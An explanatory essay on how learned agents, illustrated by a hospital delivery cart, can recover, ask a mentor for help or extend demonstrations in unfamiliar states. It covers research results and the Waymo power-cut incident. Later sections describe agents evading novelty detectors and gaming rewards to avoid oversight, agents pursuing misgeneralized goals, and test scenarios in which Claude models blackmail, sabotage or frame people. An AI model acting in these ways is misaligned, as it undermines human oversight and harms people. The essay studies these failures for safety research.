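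$$\mathbb{E}_{s,\hat s}\Big[\mathrm{MMD}\big(M(\cdot \mid \hat s, \pi(\hat s)),\; N(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big],$$

where MMD is the same measure of difference between samples that BEAR uses. Suppose a porter drove down the middle of a corridor, from one ceiling lamp to the next. SDC imagines the cart 10 cm to the left of the first lamp and rewards a steering command that, according to M, brings it under the second.

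SDC treats every recorded state as an equally good place to return to, although some records consist largely of poor states. It also needs CQL's penalty as an extra safeguard against unrecorded actions. Mao and colleagues designed SCAS to remove both drawbacks. It favours recorded next states s′ with a high value V:

$$N^*(s' \mid s) \propto N(s' \mid s)\, e^{\alpha V(s')}.$$

This is the reweighting that a KL penalty produces, with α in place of 1/β, so a larger α favours the better states more strongly. The policy then learns to maximise

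$$\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\alpha(V(s')-V(s))}\,\log M(s' \mid \hat s, \pi(\hat s))\Big],$$

which is large when M predicts that the policy's action will reach a good recorded next state. The average runs over recorded pairs of s and s′, so SCAS doesn't need to learn N at all.

Mao and colleagues prove that without noise, this objective alone restricts the policy to actions the demonstrator has some chance of taking. On the simulated running robot where CQL and TD3+BC went outside the recorded data, the SCAS policy stayed almost entirely within it and avoided the low-value regions. SCAS also did well on two standard benchmarks with the same settings throughout, and performed better when the researchers disturbed the robot.

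However, the proof covers only recorded states. In an unrecorded state, the way back depends on the accuracy of a dynamics model that has no data from that state. This is a reasonable risk for a nudge of 10 cm, because the floor and wheels behave much as they did nearby, and SCAS relies on the model for only one step at a time. Small disturbances during the demonstrations would give better evidence, since the porter's correction would then be recorded in the real corridor.

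The shut door differs from a small change in position or joint angle because it can't be simulated by adding noise to the recorded data, which here is a picture of an open doorway. SCAS could make the robot's behaviour worse there, because the most valuable recorded states near the door are further along the corridor, closer to the ward. A policy trained to head for those states, using a model trained only on the open doorway, would probably drive straight at the door.

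### Backing up

The cart could instead retrace its path, since it was in a familiar state a few seconds ago and has a record of its movements since then. *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) applies this idea to a four-legged robot that steers by camera. When the robot's detector flags an unfamiliar view, a heat map shows which part of the image triggered it. If the unfamiliar region is on the right, the robot turns left, and vice versa. If it is in the middle, the robot replays its stored actions in reverse. After a set number of failed attempts, it calls a person.

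The policy had learned from 30 hours of human steering, with no examples of failure or recovery. Wang and colleagues ran 20 trials of each kind of failure and compared the guided version with one that chose its recovery actions at random. A blacked-out camera or a dead end counted as handled if the robot asked for help, but in the other two situations it had to get itself out.

| Situation | Handled, guided by the heat map | Handled, random actions |
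|---|---:|---:|
| Camera blacked out | 100% | 100% |
| Dead end | 95% | 75% |
| Blocked path with a way out | 75% | 55% |
| Moving obstacle suddenly close | 85% | 55% |

The guided robot also completed a 300 m route through a building and a park, recovering from three failures without help. With only 20 trials each, a difference like 15 successes against 11 could easily be chance, though the guided version never did worse. Some of its failures on blocked paths came from false highlights in the heat map, which steered the robot back into the place it needed to leave.

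A robot that retraces its path returns to familiar places, but the demonstrations show it only moving forwards along clear paths. Replaying its movements in reverse works only if each movement can be undone, nothing has since moved into the space behind, and small errors don't accumulate. If the cart's wheels slip by 2%, it ends up 10 cm out after reversing 5 m. It can't reverse into a lift that has left, and a nurse may now be walking behind it. Rear sensors and a limit of a metre or two on reversing would prevent many of these problems. They wouldn't have helped the woman under the Cruise car, because reversing would probably have dragged her too, even though the car had just driven safely over that stretch of road.

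### A separate policy for recovery

People can also demonstrate recoveries. In Shithil and Liu's *SEVI* (2026), a robot arm learns its task by trial and error, and a second policy can take over to recover. Shithil and Liu trained this recovery policy before the trials began, using only runs in which human operators steered the robot out of near-failures. They didn't want it to learn by trial and error, because recoveries start close to the point where the robot can break something.

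Before each action, a safety model estimates the risk of a future violation, such as excessive force or a toppled object. The estimate follows the same logic as a value function:

$$R(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(s',a')\big],$$

where c is 1 if the action causes a violation and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, an action that makes a violation certain three steps later has a risk of 0.9³, or about 0.73. The model also estimates how much evidence supports its answer. The recovery policy takes over if the risk is too high or the evidence too thin, and returns control once the task policy proposes an action that passes both tests.

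Shithil and Liu tested the system on two simulated tasks and on a real robot arm that plugged in a USB connector. The system had 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than earlier recovery-based methods, and the highest final success rate of the methods they compared. They give no formal guarantee, because both the safety model and the recovery policy learn from limited data.

This is the best-supported way back to known states, because a person has shown the robot how to leave a state like the present one. Its weakness is that when the evidence is too thin to trust the task policy, the robot switches to the recovery policy without applying the same test to the recovery action. The recovery policy also learned to lower the estimated risk, with no penalty for entering states where that estimate rests on little evidence. A connector stuck at an odd angle may be close enough to a demonstrated recovery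 for this to work. At the shut fire door, however, a recovery policy trained on carts that had drifted towards a wall would be extrapolating, just as the task policy was. Testing the recovery action too would at least reveal this, and the cart could then stop, if stopping there is safe, or call a porter.

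## Asking a mentor

The 100 recorded runs don't show what the cart should do at the shut fire door, but a porter can tell it. Researchers use the term *mentor* for a person or trusted system that an agent can consult while it is running. Mentors have limited time, so the agent has to decide when a question is worth asking. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives conditions under which an agent can ask less and less often and still end up almost as safe as its mentor.

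### The chance of getting through every step

At each step t, the agent sees a state x_t and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor reveals the action they would take under their policy π^m, and the agent takes it. The payoff μ_t(x, a) is the probability that action a in state x avoids a catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error.

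The chance of getting through all T steps is the product of the payoffs. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance minus its own:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, a_t).$$

Most learning theory requires only that the average loss per step shrinks. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions does well by that standard because its error rate is only 0.1%. But if each mistake carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret, not just average regret, to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows.

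The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers. For example, a cart that squeezes past a closing door learns that nothing happened, but not whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million.

### Carrying an answer over to a similar state

If an answer in one state revealed nothing about any other, the agent would have to ask in every new state. Plaut and colleagues assume that answers carry over between similar states, which they call *local generalization*. For some number L and any two states x and x′,

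$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

The left side is the difference in safety between the mentor's action for x and the mentor's action for x′ when each is taken in state x. If L is 0.1 and the states are 0.02 apart, using the mentor's action for x′ in x lowers safety by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Whether this assumption holds depends on how the designer measures distance. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and one 3.1 mm. They usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps for any spot over 3 mm, the assumption fails under a measure based on width alone, and a better measure would place the two spots far apart. The cart likewise needs a measure that treats an open doorway and a shut one as far apart.

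The agent only needs the distance from the present state to the nearest relevant state in which the mentor has answered, so it could use a novelty detector's score without knowing L or the measure itself. However, the proofs assume that this score is always right, and real detectors fall well short of that.

### Why similarity is not enough

Similarity between states does not by itself make an agent safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which an agent asks its mentor falls to zero over time, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This is true even if the states are drawn at random and the agent knows L and every state in advance.

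To illustrate their proof with numbers, suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, there are two possible actions, and L is 1. Divide the range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one action has no risk, while the risk of the other rises from zero at the edges to one in 20,000 in the middle. A separate coin toss decides which action is safe in each section, so an answer in one section gives no clue about the others.

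An agent that makes a million decisions and asks 1,000 questions can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 of the 10,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, and it guesses wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess has, on average, only a one in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe, but after all of them the agent has about a 0.001% chance of having avoided it.

This worst case arises only if the mentor's policy switches between actions in thousands of arbitrary places, and in more places the longer the agent runs. Porters are unlikely to behave like that, but to get a guarantee, the designer has to make this an explicit assumption about their policy.

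### When the agent can stop asking

The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of states for which the set contains a policy for every possible combination of two actions. For example, the rules "wait if the corridor is more crowded than some limit, otherwise drive on" have a VC dimension of 1, because no limit makes the cart wait in one corridor but drive on in a more crowded one.

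A finite VC dimension is enough if the states are not too concentrated, meaning that no group of states is more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed baseline, where σ is a constant. If an adversary can choose the states freely, the set instead needs a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes an adversary could force on the best possible learner.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and uses the weights to propose an action. At random times, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate that predicted the wrong answer. Before acting, it also finds the nearest stored state in which the mentor chose the proposed action. If that state is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor. This test covers unseen actions as well as unseen states. The agent would ask before turning right at the familiar pharmacy junction, because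 no porter has turned right near there.

The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance test limits the added risk of catastrophe from each one to Lε. If the cart makes 300 mistakes in its lifetime, with L = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, they add at most 3 percentage points to its total risk.

In the 2025 version, the total regret and the share of decisions on which the agent asks both shrink roughly as

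$$T^{-1/(2n+2)},$$

where n is the number of dimensions of the state. (The 2024 version has slightly lower regret in the long run but asks more questions.) Both go to zero, but very slowly when n is large. Leaving out constants and logarithms, an agent that makes a million decisions asks about 3% of the time if n is 1, 53% if n is 10, and 93% if n is 100. With ten dimensions, it would have to run for 10²² decisions before the rate fell to 10%.

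The rate is so slow because the agent starts with no data and has to ask questions across the whole space of states. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of demonstrations could greatly reduce the number of questions. The porters' 2,000 recorded decisions would serve as questions already answered, though nobody has yet proved how many further questions they would save.

### Mistakes that change what comes next

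The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor in the same sequence of states. If the cart falls down a stairwell, it is then compared with a mentor at the bottom of the same stairwell, who can't do any better. The 2025 paper instead compares separate runs by the agent and the mentor from the same starting point, so the agent's regret includes everything it loses by ending up in worse states.

No agent can do well by this standard without outside help or some other assumption. Suppose one of two untried doors leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with no way back. An agent that learns only by trying has no reason to prefer either door, but an agent that can ask a mentor who knows where they lead needs only one question to choose correctly.

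Suppose each of T decisions earns a reward between 0 and 1, and let R be the earlier model's bound on total regret, with regret now summed over decisions. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most (T + 1)R. Roughly speaking, the agent's path departs from the mentor's with probability at most R, and it can then lose at most the reward from all T decisions. With 1,000 decisions and R = 0.02, the agent loses at most the full reward from about 20 decisions.

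Since R goes to zero, so does the average loss per decision. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown environment with infinitely many states, irreversible mistakes and no resets. They also think the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of distance, a complete view of the state and a computationally intensive search through the possible policies.

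### Other rules for when to ask

An older approach allows no mistakes. In "knows what it knows" learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008, the learner must either answer accurately or say that it doesn't know, and it sees the right answer only when it says it doesn't know. Suppose the cart has 1,000 candidate rules for how porters behave, and one of them is correct. It acts when all the remaining rules agree and asks when they don't. Every answer eliminates at least one rule, so it asks at most 999 questions and never makes a mistake.

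A cart that followed the majority of the remaining rules and always saw the right answer afterwards would make at most nine mistakes, because each mistake would eliminate at least half the rules. But it wouldn't know in advance which decisions would be wrong. Plaut and colleagues also accept some mistakes, and rely on similarity to limit the harm from each one.

Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning* (2019) lets the agent hand decisions to a mentor while it works out which environment it is in. According to Plaut and colleagues, the agent can eventually surpass its mentor, who only has to avoid unsafe actions and have some chance of taking the best one. This is an advantage over agents that can only approach their mentor's performance. But the method requires a finite number of states and of hypotheses about the environment, and its bound on regret grows in proportion to the number of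 states, so it is hard to apply when the states are camera images.

Robots that plan with language models can decide when to ask for help by using conformal calibration, which also sets thresholds for alarms. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren, Dixit and colleagues have the model list several possible next steps with a probability for each. The robot keeps every step whose probability is above a calibrated cut-off. If only one remains, it takes that step. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

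Suppose the hospital has 99 test decisions with known right answers, and wants the right action to be among the options 95% of the time. The cut-off is the fifth-lowest probability the network gave to a right answer, say 0.15. If the network gives driving on 0.7 and waiting 0.2 at the shut door, both are above the cut-off, so the cart asks. If it gives driving on 0.97, the cart drives on without asking. The 95% guarantee applies only to decisions like those in the test, so it doesn't cover the door.

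*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) reports a similar weakness. Trinh, Danesh and colleagues trained agents on levels of the video game CoinRun in which the coin always lay at the end, and then moved the coin. Asking a mentor improved results with every rule they tried for deciding when to ask. But agents that relied on their own internal signals tended to ask only after they had gone wrong, apparently because their networks did not represent the coin. A network trained only in corridors with open doors might likewise fail to represent the door.

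The four-legged robot that retraces its steps asked for help in nearly every trial with a blacked-out camera or a dead end. But those trials are a much easier test than a coin in the wrong place, because the robot either sees nothing or has nowhere to go.

### When the mentor is slow

In the theory, the mentor answers at once, however many agents are asking. A real agent needs something safe to do while it waits. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that a truck that gets no reply makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with their helpers, but this does not cover a car that is still connected and waiting in a long queue.

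During the San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars created a backlog of requests by asking for confirmation at dark signals, a precaution the company had introduced early in its deployment. According to Waymo's filing to a California regulator (Waymo, 2026), the first signals went dark around noon and caused no notable trouble for hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed, leaving some cars standing at junctions. Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes later.

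Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the queue. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

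The people trying to clear the streets also had to wait for help. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold.

Waymo's account points to the backlog rather than a lost mobile connection, which experts quoted by Axios first suspected. This fits Koopman's view, reported by Fortune (2025), that the problem was an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Smith adds that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than the shortage of helpers alone would.

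Such a queue can form suddenly. If 1,000 cars each ask once in ten hours and each answer takes two minutes, they keep about three helpers busy. If something makes every car ask six times an hour, they need 200. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 helpers were on duty in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000. Seventy helpers could answer 35 questions a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars would get an answer every 29 minutes and spend about 19 of those minutes waiting. At any moment, roughly 650 cars would be waiting.

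Waymo's real figures may be much better than these. The company wrote in its letter that the average wait for an answer is a matter of seconds, and that cars resolve most requests themselves before anyone replies. If each answer took ten seconds of a helper's time, the same surge would need only 17 helpers. Outsiders can't check how often cars ask, because all seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

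Even if agents rarely ask questions on average, one event that makes them all ask at once can therefore overload the mentor. If a fire drill shuts every door in the hospital, ten carts call the same porter. Each call takes two minutes, so the last cart waits 18 minutes. In a real fire, the porter may be moving patients and not answer at all.

Extra helpers are expensive because most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Sharing one answer among many agents is cheaper. Waymo now has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that the company can notify the whole fleet of an outage so that cars no longer need to request help at each dark junction. Like local generalization, this assumes that an answer for one dark junction is also safe at the next.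 That answer would be wrong at a junction where a police officer is directing traffic, as officers were in San Francisco that day, so cars still need to recognise when an officer is present and either request help or follow the officer's directions.

### When the mentor is wrong

In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped near a school bus and asked a remote helper whether the bus had active signals. The helper answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Six vehicles in all passed the stopped bus, and none crashed.

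All seven companies had assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argues that this case casts doubt on the claim. A car can reject some bad advice, such as a suggested path through a cyclist it has detected. But it asks a question because it is unsure of the answer, so it is often poorly equipped to detect a wrong one.

Regret compares the agent with the mentor, so it doesn't measure the mentor's own risk of causing a catastrophe. If the mentor has a 10% chance of causing one over the agent's lifetime, an agent with zero regret has the same 10% chance. Plaut and colleagues recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that if there is none, it may be better not to use such an agent.

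The theory also assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy, so the same state always gets the same answer. A tired porter who presses the wrong button breaks that assumption. The cart then repeats the mistake, because it stores the answer and reuses it in similar states without asking again. The hospital could have a second porter review each answer before the cart reuses it. If each porter independently misses an error 1% of the time, both miss it once in 10,000 cases, but two people looking at the same blurred picture may well make the same mistake.

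### When the mentor knows no more than the agent

A porter who looks at the fire door through the cart's camera sees the same grey panel and can't tell from the picture whether the door shut for a drill or a fire, so the porter is guessing too. The porter's guess may still be better than the network's, because the porter knows what fire doors are for.

The porter may also have information that the cart lacks, perhaps from an announcement over the loudspeakers. That makes the answer much more valuable, but it conflicts with the theory, in which the mentor's action depends only on the state the agent observes. Suppose the porter answers "wait" on Monday because of a drill and "go round by the other lift" on Tuesday because of a fault in the door. The cart's inputs are the same on both days, so no policy based on them can match both answers. If the cart stores Monday's answer, it will wait on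 Tuesday as well.

The designer can solve much of this by adding the missing information to the state. If the fire alarm sends its status to the cart, Monday's door and Tuesday's door become different states, and the cart no longer applies the answer for one to the other. Where that isn't possible, the cart should use an answer about a fire door only on the occasion it asked.

### Rewards that distort asking

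Plaut and colleagues' agent has no reason to avoid its mentor, because it never observes a reward and a fixed rule decides when it asks. A reward-seeking cart can have a reason. Suppose it loses one point per minute, a porter takes six minutes to answer, and the cart estimates a 0.1% risk of catastrophe if it drives on. If the designer scores a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 minutes, asking saves an expected one minute but takes six, so the cart drives on. If it estimated the risk at 1%, asking would save an expected ten minutes and the cart would ask. The decision therefore depends on the network's risk estimate, and the network's estimates are least reliable in unseen states.

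The designer should therefore leave the decision to a separate detector that the reward can't influence. Even then, a policy trained with the detector in place could learn to avoid setting it off. If every alarm delays the cart by six minutes, training reinforces any habit that keeps the novelty score low, such as approaching a door at an angle that fills the camera's view with ordinary wall. The designer can reduce this risk by keeping the detector out of training and by giving it a camera that the cart can't point.

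Stopping the clock while the cart waits removes the penalty for asking, but can make asking too attractive. A cart at the pharmacy junction could call a porter, let the porter steer it to the ward while the clock is stopped, and get a perfect score without driving at all. It might seek out unfamiliar states to get that help. Cohen and colleagues propose giving interrupted tasks a utility of zero, which discourages needless questions but also necessary ones.

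Plaut and colleagues keep regret and the number of questions as separate goals because they see no clear way to choose a weight that would combine them. The hospital could do the same by setting one limit on accidents and another on calls per day, and checking the cart against both.

Constraints on the policy also limit what it can do to avoid questions. A quantilizer would choose plans that hide a door from the camera at most 1/q times as often as the porters would. Under a KL penalty, however, a large enough reward for avoiding the porter could make such plans routine.

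## Extending the demonstrations by similarity, inferred goals or stated reasons

Many designers would have the cart use the 100 runs to decide what to do at the shut fire door, rather than stop or call a porter as if the runs held no information about it. They would treat the porters' choices as evidence of something more general, such as an aim or a rule, that the cart should act on. A new porter who had only watched those deliveries would cope with a shut door.

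The practical argument for extending the demonstrations is that an agent confined to close matches would be nearly useless. With a missing mass of 2%, about a third of deliveries include an unseen state, so at 50 deliveries a day the cart would stop or call for help about 16 times. The hospital would probably switch it off, or loosen its novelty detector until the interruptions stopped. In some places, such as a freeway or an escape route, standing still can also hurt someone.

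However, a new porter knows a great deal about doors, fires and hospitals that isn't in the 2,000 recorded decisions. A cart that extends the demonstrations needs that knowledge too, and the designer has to supply it, whether through a measure of similarity, a list of goals the porters might have had, or explanations in words.

### Copying the nearest demonstration

The simplest extension is to find the recorded state most like the present one and repeat what the porter did there. For a distance measure d and recorded pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ), the cart takes the action

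$$a_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\min_i d(s, s_i).$$

Choosing actions by similarity to demonstrated states can work well. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation*, Pari, Shafiullah and colleagues (2021) trained a network to turn images into features, then averaged the actions recorded with the nearest images, giving closer images more weight. Their method was better at opening real doors than earlier imitation methods. A nearest-example rule is also easy to inspect, because a supervisor can look up the demonstrations behind any action.

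The problem is how to measure similarity between states. Suppose the cart describes each state only by its distance from the pharmacy and the length of clear floor ahead.

| State | Distance from pharmacy | Clear floor ahead | Porter's action |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Fire door, shut | 40 m | 1.5 m | None recorded |
| Fire door, open | 40 m | 12 m | Drive on |
| Lift, doors closed | 65 m | 1.5 m | Wait |

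If one designer adds up the differences in metres, the open fire door is 10.5 away and the closed lift is 25 away, so the cart drives on and hits the door. Another designer first divides each difference by the amount that number typically varies in the record, which is common practice when inputs have different ranges. If the typical variation is 30 m for position and 3 m for clear floor, the open door is 3.5 away and the lift only 0.8, so the cart waits.

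Both measures are reasonable, and neither version of the cart would detect the conflict. If each demonstration gets a weight of e^−d, the first version drives on with probability close to 1, and the second waits with probability about 94%.

Waiting is the better choice here, but the cart makes it by luck. Porters wait at a lift because its doors will open by themselves. A fire door may stay shut until somebody opens it, so the cart could wait there for hours.

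The designer could try to learn the similarity measure from the recorded demonstrations, by training it to treat two states as similar when the porters acted alike in them. But the fire door was open in every run, so the measure can't learn from these recordings how much a shut door matters. Plaut and colleagues' assumption of local generalization depends on the measure in the same way. Copying the nearest demonstration is therefore best reserved for states that differ only slightly from a demonstrated one, such as when a bed stands 20 cm further out than usual.

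### Inferring what the porters wanted

*Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. In the standard formulation, from Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), the learner looks for a reward r under which no policy π does better than the demonstrator's policy π_d:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_d}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{for every } \pi.$$

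Inferring goals is appealing because a goal can apply in states where no recorded action does. Given the porters' goal, the cart could plan a way to achieve it from in front of the shut door.

Many rewards satisfy this condition. Ng and Russell pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere always does, since every policy then earns the same. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ leaves the best policy unchanged for any function Φ of the state. With γ = 1, the additions along a route cancel except at its two ends, so the total reward changes by the same amount for every route between the same two places.

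The harmful ambiguity concerns things that never varied in the record. Suppose pushing through the door takes one minute, going round by the other lift takes five, and waiting for somebody to open the door takes ten. Three candidate goals explain all 100 runs equally well, because no run included an obstacle that would distinguish them. The table lists each option's score in minutes, with a penalty of 100 for forcing a door and 20 for leaving the usual route.

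| Candidate goal | Push through | Go round | Wait |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Arrive soon | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Arrive soon, force nothing | 101 | 5 | 10 |
| Arrive soon, force nothing, keep to the usual route | 101 | 25 | 10 |

Each candidate recommends a different action. More runs of the same kind won't distinguish between them, but one staged run with the door shut would help a lot. If the porter goes round, only the second candidate explains it. A list of candidates is useful even if the cart never acts on it, because the hospital can use it to choose which conditions to stage next.

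Demonstrations can also leave it unclear whether a choice reflects an aim or a mistake. At the pharmacy junction, porters chose the eight-minute route nine times as often as the four-minute one. Learning methods often model people as choosing an action with probability proportional to e raised to its value. Under that model, the nine-to-one odds mean that driving on was worth log 9, or 2.2 units, more than turning left. If each extra minute lowers a route's value by one unit, something about the slower route must be worth 6.2 minutes to the porters. They might be keeping the other corridor quiet for its operating theatres, or they might be following habit, which the cart shouldn't treat as a goal. Both explanations fit the porters' daytime choices, but they imply different choices at night, when the theatres are empty.

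Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to settle such questions. A badly wrong account of what people want, paired with a badly wrong account of how they choose, can be about as simple as the correct pair. The designer has to add assumptions about which of the porters' habits are mistakes.

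An agent that maximises a single inferred goal runs the usual risk of exploiting a flawed reward. A more careful agent keeps all the candidate goals and picks the action whose worst case is least bad. In the table, that action is waiting, with a worst case of ten minutes, compared with 25 for going round and 101 for pushing.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar idea. It treats a designer's written reward as evidence about the designer's aims rather than as the aim itself. In its example, a robot's designer had only dirt paths and grass in mind. When the robot meets lava, which the reward wasn't written to rank, cautious planning takes it round. But this only protects against costs that appear in at least one candidate goal. None of the three goals above includes the cost of blocking an escape route, so in a real fire the cautious cart would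 wait where it blocks people's way out.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

A trained policy can make the same mistake even if no reward is written down. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

The best-known example comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In their CoinRun experiment, agents were trained with the coin always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the monsters and pits. The reward was correct throughout training, but it never distinguished getting the coin from going right. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer. In another game, agents had to open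 chests with keys, which were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, the agents kept collecting more than they could use.

These were small networks trained from scratch. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) later proved that training for the best average score can leave an agent with the wrong goal, because failing in rare levels barely lowers that average. Training to minimise the worst shortfall in any level prevents this in theory. In their grid-world tests, existing methods of this type were more robust but didn't always find the right policy. These methods also need a simulator that can generate levels where the wrong goal shows, such as one with a shut fire door.

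Larger models still have this problem. The robot model made much the same mistake as the CoinRun agents. After researchers swapped two objects, it tracked the wrong one, even though it had also received a written instruction naming the right one.

### Giving reasons as well as examples

A porter could settle much of this by explaining the detour: "I went round because you never force a fire door, and a cart left in front of it blocks the way out." This explanation rules out two of the three candidate goals and adds a harm, blocking the exit, that none of them included. The cart needs a model that understands language to use the explanation, so most of the evidence about training on reasons comes from language models.

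Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a document that gives such reasons, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude. Earlier guidance listed separate principles. The new document mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for a few cases where the stakes are especially high.

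They also argue that a model that learns always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when this doesn't serve the person, might infer that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. It might then carry that trait into other conversations. The inferred goal is again ambiguous, because the same examples fit both a caring adviser and a self-protective one.

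Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether adding reasons improves on examples alone. Their three tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could advance a strong goal by blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, different kinds of extra training and measured how often it did these things.

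| Extra training | Amount (tokens) | Misaligned actions |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In both smaller sets of similar dilemmas, the researchers kept only examples in which the assistant did nothing wrong. For the second set, they had told the model that wrote the examples to think about its role, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, then deleted that instruction before training. The answers in this set were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation instead of ignoring the bait. So the trained model learned much more from the same kind of right action when the answer included a reason. The deleted instruction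 may also have improved the answers in other ways, and the experiment can't fully separate the effects of those improvements from the effect of the reasons.

The result from the advice examples is more impressive because these examples differ so much from the test. In them, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, while in the test the model itself can act. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Without the final step in producing it, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution, the rate of misaligned actions rose to 19%.

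Another drawback of training on dilemmas like the test was that it reduced misbehaviour in the test but not in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such dilemmas, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test. Yet in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, its successor in this line of work. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it removes the warning sign but leaves most of the problem. The hospital would make the same mistake if it trained the cart on the door it uses for the final inspection.

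The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution mixed with stories of AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories targeted blackmail. In smaller-scale experiments, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers propose that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned from its general training text, including fiction about dangerous machines. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

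OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from training on documents that portray aligned or misaligned AIs. Training on the misaligned ones made a model behave worse in settings similar to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference which set the model was trained on. The documents may partly explain the disagreement with Anthropic's results, since OpenAI's came from an earlier study and Anthropic's described one model's character in detail. Differences between the models or the tests could equally explain it.

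In December 2026, Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This should temper the most hopeful reading of *Teaching Claude Why*, which came out seven months earlier.

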